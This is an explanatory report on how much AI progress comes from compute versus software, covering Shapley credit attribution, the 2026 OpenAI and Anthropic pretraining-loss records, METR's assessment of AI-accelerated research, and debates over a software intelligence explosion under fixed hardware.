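Leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If supply continues to grow 2.5-fold a year, the computing power used for training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely.

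### How Ho and colleagues divided the credit

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the past improvement in language models came from compute and how much from software. Between 2014 and 2023, training compute grew about a million-fold, while better pretraining software had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000. Effective compute therefore grew 22 billion-fold, and actual compute accounts for about 58 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

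That calculation treats every multiple of effective compute as equally valuable. Ho and colleagues therefore also measured how much each factor reduced perplexity. The credit for each factor depends on which one changes first, as in Patel and Han's experiment with old and new data. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would lower it to 40, better software alone to 70, and both together to 28. Software would then get credit for a drop of 30 points if it changed first, but only 12 if compute did.

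| Order of the changes | Reduction credited to compute | Reduction credited to software |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 60 | 12 |
| Software first | 42 | 30 |
| Average | 51 | 21 |

Each factor's average is its Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, which studies how partners can divide a joint gain. In this example, compute gets 51 of the 72 points, or 71 percent. Ho and colleagues had four factors: model size, amount of data, and how efficiently software uses each. These can change in 24 orders.

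For pairs of models between 2012 and 2021, compute got 60 to 95 percent of the credit and software 5 to 40 percent.

| Older model | Newer model | Compute | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59 percent | 41 percent |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81 percent | 19 percent |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89 percent | 11 percent |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93 percent | 7 percent |

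Software's share in the last row would be low even if software had kept halving the compute needed every eight months. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-3 took about 6,900 times as much training compute as the 2018 transformer, and OpenAI released it only 20 months later. At that rate of halving, software would have cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 6 in that time. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in software progress after 2018, and they likewise think software's share fell because spending on compute accelerated.

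Compute is less dominant in image recognition. Using the same method, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25 to 70 percent of the improvement to algorithms, 30 to 55 percent to compute and 10 to 30 percent to data.

### Would faster software reverse the result?

Ho and colleagues' result depends on software improving more slowly than compute grows. If compute grows by a factor g each year and software efficiency by a factor s, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is:

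ln g ÷ (ln g + ln s)

With g at 5, the recent rate for the largest language models, the shares are:

| Software progress per year | Compute's share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 percent | 41 percent |
| 5 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 | 41 percent | 59 percent |
| 60 | 28 percent | 72 percent |

Any software rate above 5 would therefore give software the larger share. Ho's later guess of 10 would put software ahead in recent years, but because that guess includes post-training, it would not overturn the result for 2014 to 2023. The highest estimates, up to 60, are for catch-up progress, not new abilities at the frontier.

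The older result isn't certain either. Training compute grew about fourfold a year in that period, so software would have needed a halving time of less than six months to outpace it. Ho and colleagues' interval includes such halving times. Correcting for the bias Whitfill found would instead lower the software rate and raise compute's share.

Compute probably contributed more than software to pretraining. Since reasoning models appeared in 2024, software may have contributed as much as compute, or more, to overall ability. But some of the apparent software gains probably come from unreported post-training compute.

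### Can the two be separated?

The test with old and new computers worked because the same programs could run on both. Large AI models depend much more on their hardware. DeepSeek-V3's training run took 57 days on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, about 100 times that of P100s. The same number of P100s would have taken about 16 years at equal utilisation. Many of DeepSeek-V3's methods would have been of little use in 2016.

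Growth in compute also raises the measured rate of software progress, by about 63 percent a year in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the transformer with the LSTM. If measured software progress is 3-fold a year and compute grows 4.1-fold, compute accounts for 56 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Attributing the 63 percent to compute instead of software raises compute's share to 76 percent. Both shares are defensible, because the 63 percent gain required both the transformer and larger compute budgets.

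Number formats raise the same problem. DeepSeek's 8-bit training needed both a chip with a fast 8-bit mode and software that kept rounding errors small. Suppose that together they double training speed, but either alone gains nothing. Whichever is added second then gets all the credit, and the Shapley method averages over both orders, so each gets half. This may be a fair way to divide credit for past gains, but it is a poor guide to what would happen without one of them, since the whole gain would disappear if the chip had no fast 8-bit mode.

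| Comparison | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software and chip quality | Software efficiency grows about 3 to 10 times a year; price-performance and energy efficiency grow 1.3 to 1.5 times | Software is clearly faster |
| Software and total training compute | Compute grows 4 to 5 times a year; software about 3 times for pretraining and perhaps 10 times for all training | Compute is faster for pretraining; software may be faster once post-training counts |
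| Credit for past improvement | Compute got 60 to 95 percent for models from 2012 to 2021 | Compute contributed more to pretraining; the split for recent models is uncertain |
| Software and hardware as separate causes | The transformer saves more in larger runs, and 8-bit training needs suitable chips | Only partly separable; the split depends on who gets credit for joint gains |

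## Why has pretraining loss fallen faster since early 2026?

Evidence on software progress in closed models has come mostly from outsiders' guesses about compute. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their own records of base-model loss over several years. Loss fell faster in 2026 at both companies, though the change is much clearer at OpenAI. Neither record includes each model's training compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the faster decline came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

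### What OpenAI published

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. He admits that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for such standards is more urgent.

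*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. For every token in the test text, the program looks up the probability that the model gave to the correct token, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. Reversing the logarithm gives a typical probability for the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean). The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

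| Point in OpenAI's record | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 percent |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47 percent |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further large gains in ability | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that date, loss fell by 0.022 per year, and afterwards it fell by 0.156 per year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. They excluded an internal OpenAI model from the fit.

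The factor of seven is approximate, since 13 models are few for a fit with two slopes. METR gets from 4 to 10 depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Progress was also uneven during the slow period. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out about a year apart at most. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss then hardly moved for almost three years, with GPT-5.2 little better than GPT-4 on this measure. Since February 2026, loss has fallen at most twice as fast as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An explanation therefore has to cover the flat years as well as the recent fall.

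### Why larger runs alone should bring a slowdown

Loss falls as a power law when compute grows, which Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, calls one of the most critical empirical findings in the field. For a fixed method, the law has this form:

L = E + k × C^−α

E is the loss that no model can remove, C is training compute, and k and α are constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so loss falls by less each year. For example, if the removable part is 0.60 and a year's growth in compute cuts it by 8 percent, loss falls by 0.048 in the first year, 0.044 in the second and 0.041 in the third. To make loss fall faster, a developer has to increase compute faster than before or change the method.

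The same formula gives a rough estimate of the compute OpenAI would have needed to lower the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 with GPT-4's methods. OpenAI has not published E or α for its code sample, so the table shows results for two plausible values of each.

| Loss that no model can remove (E) | Compute needed if α = 0.05 | Compute needed if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 times GPT-4's | 6 times GPT-4's |
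| 0.3 | 283 times GPT-4's | 17 times GPT-4's |

If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the four estimates range from 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, well within reach of the largest runs of 2025, to 5.7 × 10^27, more than all of Colossus 2 could provide in 90 days. The record alone therefore isn't enough to establish that OpenAI needed better methods. But GPT-5.2 was still near GPT-4's level, so nearly all of the gain came within about a year. Compute usually grows fivefold in a year, which would almost cover the lowest estimate but fall far short of the other three.

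### A delayed catch-up

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI did several years of normal scaling at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph, OpenAI had a new model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 came about five or six months after Spud. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time to scale up at least once more.

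On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once and then used computing power it already had. gw does not insist that this is true, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or 16-fold over two years. If pretraining software improved threefold a year in the same period, the stored-up research contributed another factor of 9. Together, these would multiply effective compute by 144, which is enough to explain three of the four estimates in the table. However, 16-fold is a generous estimate of the growth in pretraining compute, because much of the new computing power went to answering users' requests and to reinforcement learning.

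GPT-4.5 fits this account well. OpenAI released this unusually large model in early 2025, then returned to smaller ones for GPT-5. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. So part of the 2026 fall in loss only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier by making a model bigger.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns of the same mechanism if companies agreed to limit loss but continued their research. Unused methods would pile up, and a company that dropped the limit could quickly return to near the old trend. If gw is right, the same thing happened at OpenAI without any agreement.

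The evidence for the pause is the weak point of this account. gw relies on what people in the field commonly believe and on a remark by an executive with a product to promote, and OpenAI did try at least one larger run, GPT-4.5. If the account is right, the acceleration came from engineering and spending and didn't require a breakthrough. It should also be temporary, because a company can use up a backlog only once.

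### Could the graph be misleading?

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small.

One known complication is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is not clear whether the published losses correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its loss rises from 0.91 to 0.96. That would hide more than two years of progress at the old rate.

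An uncorrected tokenizer change like this could therefore make loss seem to have fallen more slowly in the years after GPT-4 than it did, and so make the later acceleration look larger. It could not produce the fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. It also doesn't affect the quick fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because both models used the same tokenizer.

The choice of test text also affects the measured loss. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. A larger share of code would lower the loss on OpenAI's code sample more than it would improve the model at other things. That gain from data would be real, but narrower than the graph suggests.

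### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded on December 4 with its own loss curve, which Jared Kaplan presented in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and also proposed the 2020 rule for dividing a training budget.

Techkoll reports that METR then updated its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels are not comparable, but the shapes of the curves are still informative.

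The acceleration is less likely to be entirely an artefact because it also appears at a second company on a second test. The difference between the companies also supports gw's account, in which OpenAI was making a delayed catch-up after stalling. If new methods or AI assistance had sped up pretraining across the industry, Anthropic's curve should have bent about as sharply as OpenAI's. It bent only weakly, which fits gw's account because Anthropic had not stalled. Anthropic's weak bend still needs a separate explanation.

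### Why capability scores show no matching bend

Loss describes only the base model, and Kaplan stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The scores appear to come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines benchmark results and on which 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

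According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggest a reason. Benchmark scores can rise because pretraining loss falls, but also because models get better at using a long series of output tokens, such as a chain of reasoning, while loss hardly changes. The researchers suggest that the proportions of these two sources of progress in OpenAI's models have varied over time. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

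If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's models improved mainly through reasoning training while their loss was flat, and pretraining began to account for some of the improvement in 2026. The overall capability trend could stay fairly straight even though its source changed, so a smooth curve isn't good evidence of many small, regular improvements.

### Did AI help to find better methods?

The third explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research itself. The closest look at this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026), the assessment's main finding was that the pace of Anthropic's capabilities progress had about doubled in a year. This crossed a threshold that Anthropic had defined for acceleration through AI.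 Progress was measured with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which includes the effects of reinforcement learning, so the result is not directly comparable with loss.

Anthropic's staff also informally estimated that AI tools had made researchers 12 times as productive. If the pace of progress only doubled, either those estimates are far too high or something other than researchers' time, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress.

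Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers can check METR's general conclusions against little more than a graph of index scores.

METR said it was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) wonders how much this rules out. Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, during the period. dprkay replotted METR's data and found that a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old pace, also fits quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not necessarily against this combination. The scores have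 wide error bars, so the data can't distinguish a doubling of the pace from a jump with a smaller acceleration.

Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. A third researcher favoured a factor unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration occurred at OpenAI, while Anthropic's scores show nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled. If AI assistance had added to the gains from reasoning training, the frontier should have sped up twice, to four times its original pace. Instead, each company sped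 up once, by about the same factor. The simplest conclusion is that large-scale reasoning training reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), supports the first half of this argument. It compared several possible curves for four measures of capability. On three of the measures, reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by progress 2 to 3 times as fast as before. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

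The second half is less certain. Anthropic released a model with reasoning training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's account holds only if the company did not scale up this training until much later. The account also does not explain the loss records, because reinforcement learning barely changes loss. It could explain METR's index for Anthropic, but not the bend in OpenAI's curve.

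AI assistance could in principle explain both, but the timing fits OpenAI's case poorly. dprkay guesses that a better method takes three to six months to show up in pretraining. The methods behind a model released in February or March 2026 would then date from the autumn of 2025 or earlier, when AI agents were much weaker research assistants. Assistance is a more plausible explanation for the later part of the fall in loss, up to GPT-6.2. OpenAI itself places the largest effect in the future. The post says an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

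These explanations also imply different roles for engineering and breakthroughs. If the cause is late reasoning training, then one older advance, closer to a breakthrough than most, spread from company to company, and each company needed a lot of engineering to use it at scale. If the cause is AI assistance, the progress could have come from engineering or from a breakthrough. An AI agent that tests hundreds of settings and small changes speeds up engineering, as the agents in the NanoGPT contest did. If an agent found a new principle, that would be a breakthrough, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published one that explains the fall in loss.

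### The data that would decide it

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, larger runs would explain the fall. If they lay well below it, methods or data must have improved.

Davidson (2026) proposes a more exact test in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 3.3.

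That figure combines the gain from new methods with the extra benefit they bring in a larger run. To separate the two, the company also trains a small model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain at equal compute is a factor of 2.5. Davidson thinks companies probably make the first comparison every few months, and asks them to publish the data for both.

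For OpenAI, the useful comparison would be between its methods from early 2024 and early 2026 at equal compute. Ordinary research, at threefold a year, would produce about a ninefold gain over two years, which gw's account would explain without further assumptions. A much larger gain would mean that research had sped up. OpenAI would still have to say whether the gain came from one new method or dozens of small ones, and whether people or AI systems had found them.

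## Could software progress continue without more computing power?

Developers have improved their software and added chips in the same years, so past trends don't directly show what would happen to software progress if the supply of chips stopped growing. The answer matters for export controls and for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster than anyone can build data centres.

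A shortage of compute could slow software progress in two ways. First, researchers need compute to test ideas at large scale, because many that work in small models fail in large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company without enough compute for the larger test can't tell which ones these are. Second, a shortage would limit the gains from known methods. Some, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, so their benefit stops growing if the runs stop getting larger.

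### Which innovations need large runs?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot in large runs but does little good, or even harm, in small ones. The paper classifies seven innovations and estimates their compute-equivalent gains from published results.

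| Innovation | Class | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1, but the model writes text 12 times as fast |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1, but attention runs 2 to 4 times as fast |

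The largest gains are all in the compute-dependent class. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by a member of the team, attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain to this class. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates in the table put its share at 86 to 89 percent, if the gains multiply cleanly. Some of these estimates are very rough. For example, the figure of 11 for mixture of experts is the ratio of Llama 3.1 405B's chip-hours to DeepSeek-V3's, so it includes the effect of every other difference between the two models.

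The team then trained small versions of GPT-2 with 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of full training. The gain from a method is the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number needed with the method. A gain below 1 means the method increased the compute needed.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
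|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that software can improve even on very limited hardware, because three methods together saved a factor of 3.5 in a tiny model. In the last two rows, they also see the harm nearly disappear in the larger model, as expected.

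The results fit the two classes less well than that. The combined gain of the three "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and if that continued, they would give no gain in a large model. Two model sizes and unfinished training runs are too little evidence to establish either that trend or the methods' independence. Some of the numbers also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss (3.418) than the plain model (3.542), so by the paper's definition its gain should be above 1, but it is reported as 0.96. The numbers for multi-query attention conflict in the same way.

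### Do the experiments test the claim?

A critic of an early version of the study argued that its experiments provided no evidence about compute dependence. The only compute-dependent method they tested was multi-query attention, in which all attention heads share one set of keys and values. This method is meant to shrink the cache and make inference more efficient, but the team measured training loss, which nobody expected it to improve. Developers can also calculate the saving from the size of the cache, without a large experiment.

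The team has since added sparse attention, which addresses part of the objection. But sparse attention helps mainly with very long texts, and GPT-2 could process only 1,024 tokens at a time.

The critic's more important point is that researchers can discover a method in small runs even if it helps most in large ones. The transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute in a leading training run. One H100 can do that much in about seven hours at 40 percent utilisation. If a method's savings grow regularly with compute, a series of small runs can reveal the trend. The team's own estimate for the transformer supports this, because the 20-fold saving comes from a translation model trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

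Tom Davidson, who studies AI forecasting at the research group Forethought, made a similar argument. Josephson replied that leading companies now consider an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s small, although it would have been enormous a few years ago. In Josephson's view, such mid-sized runs are probably enough to identify the best ideas, so companies with a lot of compute keep an advantage without testing everything at full size. This is a reasonable reply, but in making it Josephson concedes that discovery doesn't require the largest runs.

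### What DeepSeek-V3 shows about restricted chips

Sanderson and colleagues treat DeepSeek-V3 as a real case of progress under export controls. It matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with about an eleventh of the chip-hours, on chips with slower connections. They infer that export controls cannot fully prevent a country from developing models close to the best, and that software would keep improving even if the supply of compute stopped growing.

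The DeepSeek case supports the first conclusion better than the second. DeepSeek had 2,048 modern chips, and V3's pretraining took about ten times as much compute as GPT-3's. Josephson adds that the methods that helped V3 most were compute-dependent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

Magic, a more recent example, says it turned to algorithmic efficiency because it did not have 100,000 chips. After matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, it trained a model with ten times as much compute. That model cost about $4 million to train and predicted unseen text better than any public open base model. The estimated compute saving relative to V4 Pro's methods ranged from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on mathematics. So a company with modest hardware can find large savings, though this run used about five times GPT-3's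 compute.

### How much compute did past innovations take to develop?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured how much compute it took to discover 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. The total for the transformer was 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or a little over a day of computing on one H100.

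A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of FLOP, often because they computed the same result faster and so required no full training run. An innovation that needs little total compute can still need powerful hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, took almost no FLOP to test, but the researchers needed hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations per second, equivalent to about 50 H100s.

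Barnett also found that capping each project at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting each project to eight H100s. Researchers working under a real cap would use their compute more carefully, so such a cap might rule out fewer innovations.

On the other hand, the papers leave out failed experiments, and many leave out later tests of whether a method still helps in large models. The count also gives a minor change the same weight as the transformer, so half the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the gain.

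The compute used for experiments also grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval, 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations for which it could be measured. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Leading companies can easily supply this much compute, since their training runs have grown faster, but few universities can. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival states, which already have enough hardware. Sanderson and colleagues expect some slowdown, because they put more weight on testing at scale.

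### When would automated research speed up?

Forecasters also ask whether software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if AI systems did all AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. Forecasters call this sustained acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

The outcome depends on the returns to research, r. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, define it by what happens when total research effort to date doubles:

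doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r

At r = 1, twice the effort gives twice the efficiency. The chips can then run twice as many researchers, who need the same time as before for the next doubling. If r is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the work they have to do, and each doubling takes less time. If r is below 1, each takes longer. In this simple model, every doubling of effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before:

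| r | Efficiency gain from doubling the effort | Months for four successive doublings, if the first takes 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 12, 17, 24, 34 |

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. In one version, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight and assumed that software efficiency grew 3-fold a year. In natural logarithms:

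r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

When they measured research effort by the number of published papers instead, their central estimates were above 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. The uncertainty is wide enough to include both outcomes.

The result is also sensitive to the disputed rate of software progress. With Anson Ho's later guess of 10-fold a year, the same formula gives an r of about 2. Ho expects the higher rate to raise r several-fold, but r only doubles in this formula because it depends on the logarithm of the rate.

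### Can more researchers replace experiments?

These estimates come from years in which companies added both researchers and compute. With fixed hardware, only the number of AI researchers grows. Ho and Whitfill show that if compute provides two-thirds of the research input, r should be cut to a third of its estimated value. That would put all their estimates below 1 and reduce even an r of 2 to about 0.67.

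The cut may be too large. If better software halves the compute needed to train an experimental model, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. But this doesn't help if the experiments have to be close in size to the largest models, which always use as much compute as a company can afford.

The available data haven't settled how well researchers can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 using two statistical models, which gave conflicting results.

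Even a real bottleneck could leave room for very fast progress. Economists often combine two inputs, such as research labour L and compute K, in this way:

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. Suppose K stays at 1, ρ is −0.2 and L grows without limit. L^ρ then approaches zero, and output approaches (½)^(−5), or 32 times its starting level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 times the current pace for this value of ρ. Progress would become much faster than today before it stopped accelerating.

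METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which is some evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra AI labour produced this speedup without faster growth in compute. He still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. The argument is weaker if hiring or reasoning training caused much of the speedup.

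### Do growing training runs inflate r?

A separate problem is that some of the measured software progress came from using older methods in larger runs. These gains raise the growth rate of software efficiency used to calculate r, but they would not continue on fixed hardware.

Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Mixture of experts might cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at the scale where researchers discovered it, but by a factor of 4 after training runs had grown a thousandfold. Someone who measured the gain at the larger scale would credit research with the full factor of 4, even though more than 90 percent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, would have come from the larger runs.

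Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably compare their methods every few months, which leaves little time for runs to grow. In his invented comparison of a company's 2025 and 2026 models, the gain falls only from about 3.3 to 2.5 when the new methods are tested on the 2025 budget.

That correction would lower r by about a quarter, since r depends on the logarithm of the gain. The correction is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it could change the forecast even with Davidson's numbers, because an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, below the threshold.

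The correction is larger for estimates that span many years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare software progress from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Correcting for this difference would halve r. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer alone.

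Ho is more pessimistic. He argues that existing models of an intelligence explosion leave out the growth of training runs as a source of software progress, and so may greatly overstate what research effort can achieve. His review of the evidence made him think an explosion less likely, but he still gives about a 15 percent chance to an acceleration as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

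Ho and Davidson disagree partly because they are correcting different estimates. Ho's concern applies fully to published estimates based on long historical trends, while Davidson is guessing at what companies measure internally. Ho also accepts that the bottleneck may be weaker for progress that comes from better data. If AI researchers could keep building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, they might not need larger runs.

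Forethought adds that scale dependence makes past progress a less reliable guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower. Each increase in compute may make new methods worth using, so researchers could have far more left to discover if compute were frozen at 10^32 FLOP than at 10^27.

### Can a million AI researchers divide the work?

At r = 1.5, the doubling times in the table shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, which is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) attributes this kind of result to the standard models' assumption that progress can become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once.

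Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing, whereas a factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as much of the same product.

Trammell identifies two obstacles in AI research. The first is that some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. The second is that researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. AI systems doing research should find this easier than people do, because they can share code, records and even identical starting knowledge. But identical systems also tend to have the same blind spots, and only a limited number can usefully work together at any given time.

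The outcome depends on how quickly the tools for coordinating AI researchers improve. If the tools keep up with the number of AI researchers, the standard forecast holds. If they improve more slowly than that number grows but faster than the technology being developed, an explosion takes longer. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured this rate of improvement well, so an r above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion.

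### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Most of these questions are open to experiment:

| Question | Experiment | Result that would favour progress on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| How much does research depend on compute for experiments? | Give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and compare what they discover | Small budgets produce nearly as many useful methods |
| Can small runs identify methods that work in large ones? | Test the same methods over a wide range of model sizes | Small runs predict the large-scale gains accurately |
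| How much do growing runs inflate measured progress? | Train with each year's new methods at the previous year's budget as well as the new one | The two gains are almost equal |
| How much progress comes from data? | Change the data and the algorithms separately | Better data gives large gains without larger runs |
| How many AI researchers can work together? | Give growing teams of AI agents the same problem and the same time | Progress keeps rising as the teams grow |

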